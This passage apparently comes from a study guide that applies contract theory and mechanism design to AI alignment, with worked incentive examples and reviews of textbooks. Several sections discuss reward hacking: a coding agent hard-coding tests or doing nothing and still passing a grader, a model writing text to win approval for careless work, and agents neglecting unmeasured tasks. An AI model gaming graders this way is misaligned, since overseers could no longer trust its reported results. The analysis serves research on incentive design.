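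When actions affect one another's usefulness, the agent may have exponentially many combinations to consider. Feldman sets out the cases in which efficient algorithms exist. The survey explains the combinatorial optimisation it needs, but quickly, and it suits people who want to compute contracts rather than understand incentives. One formula for the share at which the agent switches actions has its fraction printed upside down, but the algorithm that follows uses the correct fraction.

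### The same problem in two traditions

Computer scientists and economists both have to explain why the principal doesn't sell the project to the agent. If the agent is indifferent to risk and has enough money, it can pay the project's whole expected surplus in advance and keep every reward. This removes the loss from hidden action, as fines did in the freelancer example. Dütting and colleagues rule out this sale by assuming limited liability, whereas much of the economics literature assumes that the agent dislikes risk.

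A standard economic version comes from Holmström and Milgrom. The agent chooses effort on a continuous scale, and output equals effort plus random noise. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, gives the best share of output to pay the agent as

β = 1 / (1 + r c″ σ²),

where r measures the agent's dislike of risk, c″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance of the noise. If all three equal 1, the agent gets half. If the variance doubles, the share falls to a third. If the agent doesn't mind risk at all, r is 0 and the share is 1, which amounts to selling the project.

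Economists value the formula mainly for its qualitative lesson that rewards should depend less on results when results are a noisier measure of effort. But the formula rests on particular assumptions. Novikov points out that the linear contract is optimal when the agent acts continuously over time. In a one-shot version with normally distributed noise, no optimal contract exists, because the principal can always get closer to the first best by making penalties rarer and harsher.

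Computer scientists are more likely to ask how much the principal can lose by keeping the contract simple. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen proved in 2019 that with n actions, the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best linear one. For example, suppose three actions produce rewards of 1, 10 and 100 with certainty, at costs of 0, 8.1 and 97.2. A linear contract has to offer the agent 90% of the reward to get the second action and 99% to get the third, so the principal keeps 1 either way, the same as she gets from the first action for free. If she instead pays 97.2 for a reward of 100 and nothing otherwise, she keeps 2.8.

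The ratio approaches n as the jumps between rewards grow. The loss is large only when there are many actions and both rewards and costs are widely spread, so a linear contract will do reasonably well if the principal can rule out any one of these conditions.

| | Computer science | Economics |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | A finite list | Often a continuous level of effort |
| Agent's attitude to risk | Indifferent | Often averse |
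| What prevents a sale | Limited liability | Risk aversion or limited liability |
| Typical question | How close can a simple or quickly computed contract get to the best one? | How does the best contract change with noise, cost or risk? |
| Typical answer | A ratio that holds in the worst case | The direction of an effect |

For alignment, the assumption that the agent is indifferent to risk is easier to defend than the assumption that it chooses from a finite list of actions. Standard reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, but a language model can produce more outputs than anyone could enumerate. Approximation ratios can mislead when reward is free, because they measure the principal's profit after payment. Results about which actions a contract can induce apply better to alignment.

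The vocabulary differs too. Computer scientists call the participation constraint "individual rationality", or IR, and the principal's net gain "revenue". Novikov counts contract theory as part of mechanism design, whereas Dütting and colleagues treat the two as separate.

### What the computer-science surveys leave out

The 16-page introduction does not cover the multitask problem, in which paying for measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work. Feldman's title can mislead here. An agent in her survey may choose many actions, but they all contribute to a single project. The principal pays for that project's success and wants nothing else, so the agent has no unmeasured task to neglect.

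The monograph comes closer in its section on classification, where people facing an exam or a credit check divide their effort between real improvement and gaming the score. The section is worth reading for anyone studying reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the intended work. The designer chooses how to turn observed features into a score, much as a developer designs a grader.

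The monograph mentions incomplete contracts only briefly. It gives the example of universities that expect "leadership" from candidates for full professor without defining it, refers readers to the economics literature, and moves on to ambiguous contracts. Neither work has a section on control rights, which determine who decides in situations the contract doesn't cover. For AI, these include the power to shut down or retrain a model.

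Like computer scientists, many economists neglect authority. Novikov cites an essay in a 2019 collection on the future of the field, in which the economist Dilip Mookherjee complains that mechanism design doesn't explain who holds authority in an organisation or how to prevent its abuse. Economists who study authority mostly work on incomplete contracts, the subject of Bolton and Dewatripont's Part IV.

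In return, the monograph covers some useful topics that the older textbooks lack. One is delegated search, in which an agent examines several candidates and proposes one, and the principal can only accept or reject it. Kleinberg and Kleinberg showed in 2018 that by announcing a suitable minimum standard, the principal can expect at least half of what she would get by searching herself. She doesn't need to know the agent's preferences to set the standard, which is attractive when the agent is an AI system with unknown aims. She does need to know the distribution of candidates and to judge the proposed one correctly, and the second condition fails in many of the cases that worry alignment researchers. (The monograph swaps its symbols for the two parties' preferences partway through this passage, so it needs careful reading.)

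### Notes and lectures on contracts

*Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (Stole, 2017), about 85 pages of notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, is the best free substitute for the core of Laffont and Martimort. The first half covers hidden action, including teams, linear contracts and renegotiation. The second half covers the revelation principle and hidden information. Seven pages, starting on page 29, cover contracts for agents with several tasks and fill the largest gap in the computer-science surveys. The notes have no section on incomplete contracts.

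Stole's notes accompany the last of four courses in MIT's graduate microeconomics sequence, so they assume more economics than the introduction by Dütting and colleagues. The course page also has problem sets with solutions, which the short surveys lack. *Review Notes; Contracts I* (Gitmez and Takala, 2017), on the same page, briefly summarizes efficient and optimal mechanisms and is more useful for revision than for a first reading.

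People who prefer lectures can start with a two-hour tutorial that Dütting and Talgam-Cohen gave at a computer science conference in 2019. It assumes no knowledge of contracts, and the slides and recordings are free. The first hour covers the classic theory, and the second covers robustness, learning and simple contracts. The programme included incomplete contracts only if time allowed. The reading list includes free lecture notes by Segal and Tadelis, which are longer and closer to a textbook.

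The scientific backgrounds that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences publishes with its economics prizes give overviews with little algebra. The 2016 background, on Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, is particularly useful because it covers performance pay, jobs with several tasks, incomplete contracts and control rights in one document. The 2007 background, on Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, explains incentive compatibility, the revelation principle and implementation, the study of which goals a mechanism can achieve. Both explain why results matter and who proved them, but neither is enough to learn how to solve a model.

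### Free introductions to mechanism design

Tim Roughgarden's *Twenty Lectures on Algorithmic Game Theory* (2016) is the easiest starting point for a computer scientist who wants to study honest reporting. It grew out of a Stanford course whose notes and videos are free online. Roughly the first half covers mechanism design, starting with single-item auctions, then Myerson's characterisation of truthful mechanisms, revenue and matching. Most of the rest covers how much selfish behaviour can worsen outcomes and whether simple learning rules reach equilibrium. The lectures are short, include exercises and require little beyond undergraduate algorithms and probability.

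Jason Hartline's free manuscript *Mechanism Design and Approximation* goes further into auctions that are simple but nearly optimal. In a typical result summarised by Novikov, a standard efficient auction with a well-chosen minimum price for each bidder earns at least half of the maximum possible revenue, if bidders' valuations are independent and meet certain regularity conditions. Readers who like approximation algorithms may find Hartline easier than Börgers, although Börgers is better on general theorems.

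Matthew Jackson's survey *Mechanism Theory* (2003) is closer to Börgers in outlook and much shorter. It covers mechanisms in which honesty is best whatever the others do, then those in which honesty is best on average given each agent's beliefs. It also explains the main impossibility results for both. The survey suits a mathematically confident reader who wants the theorems without applications. None of these three texts covers hidden action, so someone studying how to pay for effort can leave them until later.

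### A map of newer work

Novikov's 132-page review compares sixty years of Western mechanism design with active systems theory, a tradition that began at Moscow's Institute of Control Sciences in 1969. Its most useful parts for an alignment researcher are two tables that list the main lines of work since 2006, the assumption each one relaxes, and its leading papers. A reader who has finished an older textbook can use them to catch up on later work. The review states theorems without proofs, so it can't replace the papers.

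The basic model in the computer-science surveys assumes that an agent who is indifferent between two actions chooses the one the principal prefers. Active systems theorists call this the benevolence hypothesis, and they also study what happens without it. The assumption hardly matters with one agent, since paying the freelancer 25.01 instead of 25 breaks the tie. With several agents, the same contract may have both a good and a bad equilibrium, and ruling out the bad one can cost much more.

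Novikov leads one of the schools his review compares, so his scores for how well each covers a topic are not neutral. He also discloses that he made active use of language models to collect and organise the material, so readers have good reason to check a reference before relying on it. The review covers alignment in a single sentence, which cites one paper on combining conflicting human feedback and another on incomplete contracting.

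### When a survey can replace a book

| Resource | Best use | Background needed | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dütting and colleagues, introduction | First reading on hidden action | Linear programming | Several tasks, incomplete contracts, exercises |
| Dütting and colleagues, monograph | Proofs, and contracts for machine learning | Algorithms, probability | Control rights; little on incomplete contracts |
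| Feldman | Computing contracts for many actions or agents | Combinatorial optimisation | Several outcomes, several principals |
| Stole | Core economic models, with problem sets | Graduate microeconomics | Incomplete contracts |
| Nobel background, 2016 | Overview, including control rights | Very little | Worked solutions |
| Roughgarden | First course on honest reporting | Undergraduate algorithms | Hidden action |
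| Hartline | Simple, nearly optimal auctions | Algorithms, probability | Hidden action |
| Jackson | Main theorems on honest reporting | Game theory | Hidden action |
| Novikov | Finding papers since 2006 | One textbook | Proofs |

A survey is enough when a project has one agent, a known list of actions and an outcome that captures everything the principal wants. Someone designing payments for a data-labelling service, for example, could work from the introduction and the relevant sections of the monograph, and practise on Stole's problem sets. If the agent also has private information, the second half of Stole's notes is usually enough for a first model.

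Researchers working on reward hacking need the theory of agents with several tasks, which Stole covers briefly and Laffont and Martimort cover at more length in section 5.2. Those working on shutdown, oversight or the right to modify an AI model need incomplete contracts, but no survey here teaches the subject well enough for them to build an economic model. The 2016 Nobel background can help them decide whether the theory fits their problem, but they will then need Bolton and Dewatripont's chapters.

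## Hidden action: paying for results when effort cannot be seen

Hidden action is the part of contract theory closest to training by reward. When the agent is indifferent to risk and chooses from a finite list of actions, the problem reduces to a few linear programs, so this is a good first model to learn. Most of what the textbooks add comes from dropping one of these two assumptions.

### One linear program per action

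In the model used by Dütting and colleagues, action i costs the agent cᵢ and produces outcome j with probability qᵢⱼ. Outcome j is worth rⱼ to the principal, who sees the outcome but not the action. A contract is a list of nonnegative payments tⱼ, one per outcome. Let Rᵢ be the expected reward from action i and Tᵢ the expected payment for it. The agent's expected payoff is Tᵢ − cᵢ and the principal's is Rᵢ − Tᵢ. One action costs nothing and represents refusing the contract.

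The principal's payoff jumps whenever a change in the payments makes the agent switch actions, so she can't find the best contract with a single linear program. Grossman and Hart got around this in 1983 by fixing the action first. For each action i, the principal solves

minimise Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ

subject to Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ − cᵢ ≥ Σⱼ qₖⱼtⱼ − cₖ for every other action k, and tⱼ ≥ 0 for every outcome j.

She then keeps the action with the largest Rᵢ − Tᵢ.

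The dual program has one variable λₖ ≥ 0 for each alternative action:

maximise Σₖ λₖ(cᵢ − cₖ)

subject to Σₖ λₖ(qᵢⱼ − qₖⱼ) ≤ qᵢⱼ for every outcome j.

If action k became slightly less costly for the agent, it would be more tempting, and the principal's expected payment would rise by λₖ times the reduction in cost.

Setting every λₖ to zero satisfies the dual constraints, so the dual is always feasible. By duality, the first program is infeasible exactly when the dual objective can grow without limit. In the coding model from the previous section, honest work has an effort cost of 10 and passes four times in five. A mix of hard-coding and doing nothing passes just as often at an effort cost of 1.6. With weight 0.8K on hard-coding and 0.2K on doing nothing, the left side of every dual constraint is zero, because the pass rates match, and the objective is 8.4K. K can be as large as we like,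 so no payments make honest work the best choice. The weights also show a developer which shortcuts the grader must distinguish from honest work.

### Three actions worked through

Dütting and colleagues use one example throughout their introduction. The labels for the actions are added here.

| Action | Cost | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Expected reward | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
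| Idling | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 3 |
| Full effort | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 | 4 |

The first best here is full effort, which leaves a surplus of 4 for the two parties to share.

To get full effort when she can't see it, the principal has to make it better for the agent than moderate effort. Writing t₁ and t₇ for the payments when the outcome is worth 1 and 7, the condition is

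t₁/6 + 5t₇/6 − 2 ≥ t₁/2 + t₇/2 − 1,

which simplifies to t₇ − t₁ ≥ 3. The cheapest solution is to pay 3 for the best outcome and nothing otherwise. The expected payment is 2.5, so the principal keeps 3.5 and the agent keeps 0.5 after its costs. The agent also prefers this to idling, so the other constraint holds with room to spare. The dual confirms the answer: its solution puts 2.5 on moderate effort and 0 on idling, and its value is also 2.5.

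Moderate effort needs an expected payment of only 1, which leaves the principal 3. Idling leaves her nothing. So she pays for full effort.

The agent earns a limited-liability rent of 0.5 because the principal cannot fine it for a bad outcome. When the best outcome is worth 7, as it is here, the rent moves money from the principal to the agent without changing the action. Full effort is efficient whenever the best outcome is worth more than 4, but the principal pays for it only when that outcome is worth more than 5.5. If the value is between 4 and 5.5, she settles for moderate effort to avoid paying the rent.

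Suppose there are two levels of effort and two outcomes, and effort costs the agent c and raises the chance of success from p₀ to p₁. The bonus then has to be c/(p₁ − p₀), and the agent's rent is p₀c/(p₁ − p₀). The freelancer in the first section earned a rent of 10 because careless repairs worked 40% of the time. If they worked only 10% of the time, the rent would fall to about 1.4. A principal who pays for results therefore gains from tests that careless work rarely passes, even if careful work passes them no more often than other tests.

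A linear contract does less well here. The agent switches from idling to moderate effort when its share of the reward reaches one quarter, and to full effort when it reaches one half. The principal keeps three quarters of a reward of 4 in the first case and half of a reward of 6 in the second, so she gets 3 either way.

All three contracts leave the agent indifferent between two actions. Under the best one, the agent nets 0.5 from either moderate or full effort, and the principal gets 3.5 only because the model assumes that an indifferent agent chooses the action she prefers. If full effort actually costs 2.1 instead of 2, the agent chooses moderate effort and the principal's payoff falls to 2.5. Dütting and colleagues list this sensitivity to small errors among the drawbacks of optimal contracts, along with sometimes paying the agent less for a better outcome.

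A principal who doesn't know the costs and probabilities can estimate a good share from a sample of agents. Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, proved that a sample of order ln(1/δ)/ε² is enough to estimate her payoff from every possible share to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, regardless of the number of actions. She doesn't need to know the sampled agents' types or actions, only her average payoff across the sample from any share she might offer. The constant in the proof is large, though Høgsgaard made no attempt to reduce it. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound comes to about 1.5 million agents.

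### An open question from 2024, now settled

Standard linear programming methods take longer when the numbers in the problem have more digits. A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids this because the number of arithmetic steps depends only on how many variables and constraints there are. Nobody knew whether such an algorithm existed for linear programming in general, so the 2024 monograph on algorithmic contract theory left open whether one existed for finding the optimal contract. Novikov still listed the question as open in his November 2026 review.

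Whether an optimal contract can be computed in strongly polynomial time is no longer an open question. OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on 24 November 2026 (reported in Kalai 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, and Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). With n actions and m outcomes, the principal solves n linear programs, one for each action, each with m variables and n − 1 incentive constraints. The coefficients are differences of the given costs and probabilities, and comparing the n answers takes only a few more steps, so the whole procedure is strongly polynomial with no extra conditions on the probabilities.

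OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture that day. Huiberts explains that this rules out a polynomial version of the traditional simplex method, which moves from corner to corner along the edges of the feasible region. The disproof doesn't affect the answer for contracts, since the new algorithm must work differently.

The result makes no practical difference to anyone designing a real contract, because ordinary solvers already handle programs of this size. It also doesn't help when the list of actions is exponentially long. If an agent can combine actions, and each action adds less the more others it is combined with, finding the best contract is still NP-hard.

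### An agent that chooses imperfectly

Language models sample their outputs, and many alignment methods penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour. Suppose the agent in the three-action example chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Tᵢ − cᵢ). This policy maximises expected utility minus its KL divergence from a uniform choice, where KL divergence is a standard measure of distance between distributions. The penalty's weight, called the temperature, is 1.

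When the principal pays 3 for the best outcome, the agent gets 0 from idling and 0.5 from each of the other two actions. It therefore idles with probability 0.233 and picks each of the others with probability 0.384. The principal's expected payoff is 0.384 × 2.5 + 0.384 × 3.5, or about 2.30, down from 3.50.

The tie accounts for 0.5 of this loss, since an agent that split evenly between moderate and full effort would leave her with 3. The remaining 0.7 comes from idling. Lowering the temperature toward zero removes only the loss from idling, so the payoff from this contract approaches 3 rather than 3.5.

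| Contract | Agent that always optimises | Agent that chooses imperfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for the best outcome | 3.50 | 2.30 |
| 2.7 for the best outcome | 2.65 | 2.32 |
| 25% of the reward | 3.00 | 2.20 |
| 35% of the reward | 2.60 | 2.28 |
| 50% of the reward | 3.00 | 2.11 |

With the imperfect agent, the best contract of any kind pays about 2.7 for the best outcome, and the best linear contract pays a share of about 35%. The linear contract is worse for the principal by only 0.04, compared with 0.5 when the agent always optimises. Most of the finely tuned contract's advantage came from placing the agent exactly on a boundary between two actions.

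### Reward models as contracts

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* applies this kind of agent to language models. It treats the choice of a reward model as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower reacts. The leader knows how much the user values each response and assigns a reward r(y) between 0 and B to each response y. The language model then samples each response with probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r(y)/β), where β is the temperature. The leader maximises the user's expected value and, unlike the principal in the example, doesn't have to pay the reward.

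The KL penalty makes it a mistake for the leader to simply report what the user values. Suppose a model initially gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values them at 1 and 2. With β = 1 and those values as rewards, the model gives the neutral answer 23% of the time, and the user's expected value is 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3, it gives the neutral answer 69% of the time, and the user's expected value rises to 1.69.

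The paper proves that the best reward is a threshold. Responses worth more than the threshold to the user receive B, and those worth less receive 0. The threshold equals the average value that the user ends up with. The reason is visible in the derivative of that average V with respect to the reward for a single response:

∂V/∂r(y) = (probability of y) × (value of y − V)/β.

Raising the reward for a response helps the leader whenever its value is above the current average, so the leader sets the reward to the upper limit for every above-average response and to the lower limit for all others. The cap B keeps the model from moving too far from its original behaviour, because moving too far can produce incoherent text that still scores well.

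In practice, the researchers sample ten responses per prompt from the original model, score them, and find the threshold by bisection. They replace the sharp step with a smooth curve because a small scoring error near the threshold would otherwise flip the reward. They tested the method on two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3, with two existing ways of steering a model while it writes. Shaping raised the average reward by between 0.10 and 0.32 points in all six reported comparisons with the unshaped methods. In the slowest case, it added about 0.03 seconds to a response that took 14 seconds.

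The same reward model both guided and scored these responses, so the researchers also had GPT-4 compare outputs on 300 prompts. It rated the shaped output as good as or better than the unshaped one in 67% of cases on average, and in 59% in the weakest setting. Ties count in favour of shaping, so it would score above 50% even if the shaped and unshaped outputs were equally good overall, and the 59% result is not strong evidence that shaping helps. The averages exclude one steering method on Llama because it did not improve on the original model even before shaping.

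The theorem takes the user's values as given. If the learned values are wrong, a threshold reward exaggerates the error just as it exaggerates a true preference. The method corrects for bias in the original model but doesn't address hidden flaws in what the grader measures.

### An agent that dislikes risk

When the agent dislikes risk, the principal must trade off insurance against effort. A fixed wage protects the agent from bad luck but gives it no reason to work, and a bonus that motivates the agent also exposes it to risk.

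Suppose the freelancer values an amount of money w at √w. Careful work lowers the freelancer's utility by 2 units, and another job would give the freelancer 4 units. As before, careful work succeeds 80% of the time and careless work 40%. If the firm could see whether the work was careful, it would pay a flat 36 for careful work, since √36 − 2 = 4. When care is hidden, the payment for success must give the freelancer 5 more units of utility than the payment for failure. The cheapest way to do this is to pay 49 for success and 4 for failure. The average payment is then 40, so hidden action costs the firm 4. This extra 4 only compensates the freelancer for risk and leaves them no better off than in the other job, whereas under limited liability the agent gained what the principal lost.

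The method of fixing an action still works if we solve for the utility the agent gets from each payment instead of the payment itself. The incentive constraints remain linear in these utilities, while the expected payment becomes a convex function of them. With square-root utility, each linear program becomes a quadratic one.

With two levels of effort, the best payments wⱼ satisfy

1/u′(wⱼ) = λ + μ(1 − pⱼᴸ/pⱼᴴ),

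where u′ is the marginal utility of money and pⱼᴴ and pⱼᴸ are the probabilities of outcome j under high and low effort. The multipliers λ and μ belong to the participation and incentive constraints. If μ were zero, pay would be flat. Otherwise, pay rises with the likelihood ratio pⱼᴴ/pⱼᴸ, which measures how strongly an outcome suggests high effort. What the outcome is worth to the principal doesn't appear in the formula. Pay increases with results only if better results are also better evidence of effort, a condition known as the monotone likelihood ratio property.

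Holmström's informativeness principle, from 1979, follows from the same formula. An extra signal lets the principal reduce the cost of motivating effort exactly when the likelihood ratio still varies with that signal once the result is known. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of careful repairs and 40% of careless ones, whether or not the repairs work. The firm can now pay about 42 when the repair both works and wins approval, 32 when only one of these happens, and almost nothing when neither does. This lowers the average payment from 40 to 37.3. The firm benefits even if it doesn't otherwise care about the reviewer's opinion. Basing pay on a coin toss would only add risk, because the toss is unrelated to effort.

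With square-root utility, the extra cost of hidden action equals the squared cost of effort divided by the chi-squared divergence between the two outcome distributions. The reviewer raises the divergence from 1 to 3, which cuts the extra cost from 4 to 4/3.

The principle depends on risk aversion and on the firm's freedom to adjust every payment. If the agent is indifferent to risk and limited liability applies, the cheapest contract pays only for the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio. The original freelancer would receive a bonus only when the repair works and the reviewer approves it, and the average payment would fall from 20 to 13.3. But a signal that only distinguishes kinds of failure would be worthless, unless some kind of failure were better evidence of care than a success.

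When the agent is a trained model, reward may be free for the developer to give but still have an upper limit B. The largest difference in expected reward she can create between careful and careless work is then B times the total variation distance between their outcome distributions. She does this by giving the full reward for every outcome that is more likely under careful work and no reward for the others. The reviewer raises this distance from 0.40 to 0.48. All these cases assume that the model can influence the reviewer only by doing careful work. If it can also write text that wins approval for careless work, writing that text is a further action and needs its own incentive constraint.

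### Paying an agent that chooses its own model

Effort often varies continuously. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies an agent that takes on a task and chooses which language model to run and how many tokens to use. The customer sees only the quality of the answer and pays a share α of its value. Many providers instead charge by the token, which rewards an agent for producing more text than the task needs.

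Quality rises with tokens x as M(1 − e^(−kx)), where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k is how quickly it approaches M. If each token costs c, the agent uses none until its share α exceeds τ = c/(Mk). Above that, quality is M(1 − τ/α). The customer keeps 1 − α of this, and for a given model she does best by offering the agent α = √τ.

The agent also picks the model, which complicates the choice of share. Suppose a cheap model can reach 60% accuracy with τ = 0.04, and a strong one can reach 90% with τ = 0.09. If only one model were available, the customer's best offer would be a 20% share for the cheap model or 30% for the strong one. But when both are available, an agent offered 30% earns 10.8 with the cheap model and only 9.1 with the strong one. It therefore picks the cheap model, and the customer gets 36.4 instead of the 44.1 she expected. To get the agent to use the strong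 model, she has to offer about 41.6%, which leaves her 41.2. That is still better than the 38.4 she would get by offering 20% and having the agent use the cheap model.

At 41.6%, the agent is indifferent again. If it chooses the cheap model, the customer gets 31.7 instead of 41.2, so it makes sense for the customer to offer slightly more than 41.6%.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted their quality curves to six pairs of open-weight models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They then had simple learning algorithms play both parties, and both converged to strategies close to the predicted ones. This supports the mathematics and the fitted curves, but it doesn't show how a language model would respond to such a contract, because the agent was an algorithm designed to maximise its payoff. The theory also assumes that both sides know the costs and how much the customer values the work.

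### When a first-order condition is enough

When effort is continuous, the principal faces an incentive constraint for every alternative effort level. The first-order approach replaces them all with one requirement, that the agent's marginal benefit from effort equal its marginal cost at the intended level. The problem can then be solved with calculus, but Mirrlees pointed out in 1975 that the answer can be wrong. A point where the derivative is zero may be only a local maximum, or even a minimum. In the delegation example, at a share of 30%, the strong model's token budget satisfies the first-order condition, but the agent does better by switching models.

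In 1985, Rogerson proved that the first-order approach is valid under two conditions. One is the monotone likelihood ratio property, which makes pay increase with results. The other is that the probability of a result below any given level is convex in effort, so extra effort reduces that probability by less and less. Integrating by parts turns the agent's expected utility from pay into a constant minus a weighted sum of these probabilities. The weights are positive because pay is increasing, so expected utility from pay is concave in effort. If the cost of effort is convex, the agent's whole objective is concave, and any point with zero derivative is a global maximum.

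The convexity condition is restrictive. It fails when output equals effort plus normally distributed noise, which is probably the first example most people would write down. In 1988, Jewitt found weaker conditions on the probabilities, but they require stronger conditions on the agent's utility. With only two outcomes, it is enough that the chance of success is concave in effort, the cost of effort is convex, and the agent is paid more for success.

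Reasoning models can violate even this simpler condition. Sreenivas and Larson allow for a burn-in period, in which the model spends tokens without becoming more accurate. The agent may then prefer to spend nothing, even though a large budget satisfies the first-order condition. The KL-regularised policy in the reward-shaping paper avoids this problem. Its expected reward is linear in the response probabilities and the penalty is strictly convex, so the objective has a single peak.

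### What to read in the textbooks

Chapter 4 of Laffont and Martimort is the best place to learn the basic trade-offs. Sections 4.1 to 4.4 use two levels of effort to cover the model, the case in which hidden action costs nothing, limited liability and then risk aversion. Sections 4.5 and 4.6 add more outcomes and extra signals. Alignment researchers can skip 4.7 and 4.8, on the theory of the firm and economic applications. Section 5.1 covers more levels of effort and the first-order approach, and is worth reading straight after 4.6. (These are the printed numbers.)

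Bolton and Dewatripont's chapter 4 moves faster and is better on general methods. It starts with two outcomes in 4.1, then covers linear contracts with normally distributed noise in 4.2 and their weaknesses in 4.3. Section 4.4 gives the first-order approach and the conditions for it. Section 4.5 presents Grossman and Hart's method for a risk-averse agent, so it is the natural section to read after the linear programs. Readers can skip section 4.6, on executive pay and debt.

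Salanié's chapter 5 covers a short example, the standard model and a series of extensions. Sections 5.1 and 5.2 are good revision after either of the other books. In 5.3, only the parts on limited liability, continuous actions and additional signals are relevant to alignment researchers, who can skip the applications to insurance and wages in 5.4.

| Result | Assumptions it needs | Where to learn it |
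|---|---|---|
| Hidden action costs the principal nothing | Agent indifferent to risk; unlimited fines | Laffont and Martimort 4.2 |
| The agent earns a limited-liability rent | Agent indifferent to risk; no fines | Laffont and Martimort 4.3 |
| One linear program per action | Finite lists; known costs and probabilities; agent indifferent to risk | Dütting and colleagues |
| One convex program per action | As above, but with a risk-averse agent whose cost of effort is separate from its utility of money | Bolton and Dewatripont 4.5 |
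| Any informative signal lowers the cost of effort | Risk-averse agent; freely adjustable payments | Laffont and Martimort 4.6 |
| A first-order condition is enough | Monotone likelihood ratio and convexity in effort, or another reason for a single peak | Bolton and Dewatripont 4.4 |
| The best reward is a threshold | Free but bounded reward; KL penalty; correct user values | *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* |

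A reader who knows linear programming can start with the introduction by Dütting and colleagues, then read sections 4.3 to 4.6 of Laffont and Martimort and sections 4.4 and 4.5 of Bolton and Dewatripont. Both books leave most of their material on repeated contracting to later chapters. The textbooks assume throughout that the agent optimises exactly, so a useful exercise is to program the three-action example and vary the temperature.

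## Several tasks and several agents

Most jobs have several parts, and a grader rarely measures all of them. In the previous section's models, the reward depends on an outcome that reflects everything the principal wants. When a reward covers only part of the job, strengthening it can make the result worse. Sharing one reward among several agents causes a different problem, because each agent bears the full burden of its own effort but gets only part of the benefit.

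### One agent with two tasks

The standard model of partial measurement comes from Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). The agent chooses a list of efforts t = (t₁, …, tₙ), one for each task. These bring the principal an expected benefit B(t) and cost the agent C(t). The cost is joint, so effort on one task can make effort on another more costly. The principal sees only the measures x = μ(t) + ε, where μ describes how effort moves the measures and ε is normally distributed noise. She pays a fixed wage plus a bonus rate αᵢ on each measure. If r is the agent's dislike of risk and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, the best rates maximise

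B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα,

subject to t being the agent's own best choice under those rates. The last term is the cost of exposing the agent to risk. The fixed wage only divides the surplus between the two parties.

Suppose a programmer splits her effort between adding features, which the firm can count, and keeping the code secure, which it cannot measure. She willingly puts in 2 units of effort without a bonus and doesn't mind how she divides them. The value to the firm is the product of the two efforts, since each is worthless without the other. On flat pay she accepts the firm's request for an even split, which is worth 1 × 1 = 1. If the firm offers any bonus for features, however small, she moves all her effort to them and the value falls to 0. A penalty on features fails too, because she then stops adding them.

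The bonus in this example would destroy all the value even if the firm could count features perfectly, so the loss doesn't depend on noise or risk. Holmström and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why contracts for remodelling a home seldom reward finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial construction is more standardised, so the buyer can check quality separately.

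The example is extreme because the two tasks draw on the same pool of effort and the agent doesn't care how she divides it. In the general case, when only task 1 is measurable and the agent does some of both tasks, the best bonus rate is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)),

where σ₁² is the variance of the noise and the subscripts on B and C denote partial derivatives. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that one more unit of measured work displaces. Let the agent be indifferent to risk, so that the denominator is 1, and let the ratio be one half. If a unit of measured work is worth 1 to the principal and a unit of unmeasured work is also worth 1, the best bonus is 0.5. If unmeasured work is worth 2, the best bonus is 0. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is higher than it would be for the measured task alone.

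Weak incentives are best when the unmeasured work is valuable, it competes with the measured work for the agent's effort, and the agent will do some of the unmeasured work without a reward. The last condition is the least certain for AI. For a language model, the closest equivalent of flat pay is to stop optimising it against a score that measures only part of the work and rely on good habits from earlier training, which works only if the model has them.

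### Restricting, splitting and bundling tasks

A principal who can't reward a task can still make the alternatives less attractive. Holmström and Milgrom consider an employer who can ban a private activity, such as personal phone calls, but can't ration it. The employer should allow the activity only if the agent gains more from the time spent on it than the employer loses. A higher bonus for the main job shortens the time the agent would spend on such activities, so the employer should allow more of them. Agents whose work is hard to measure should have weak bonuses and tight restrictions. The same argument supports giving an AI agent fewer tools when its work is hard to grade, provided the developer can enforce the restriction.

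Another option is to split the job between agents. Holmström and Milgrom show that when two identical agents divide many small tasks, each task should belong to only one of them. If the two jobs require different amounts of total effort, one agent should get the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the hardest. The principal can then offer strong bonuses for the easily measured job without drawing effort away from the rest. A developer could, for example, train one model hard on passing tests and leave security review to another. But this works only for tasks that can be separated. Speed and care in writing the same piece of code can't be, so an agent rewarded for speed can still take less care.

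*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) studies a related question about copies of one model. The designer can steer each copy only through a coarse reward, such as a prompt that names broad topics. The paper proves that combining the copies' outputs can produce results the designer couldn't get from a single copy, but only in certain cases. For instance, the combined output may have a mix of characteristics that no copy would produce alone. The paper illustrates this with GPT models that compile lists of references.

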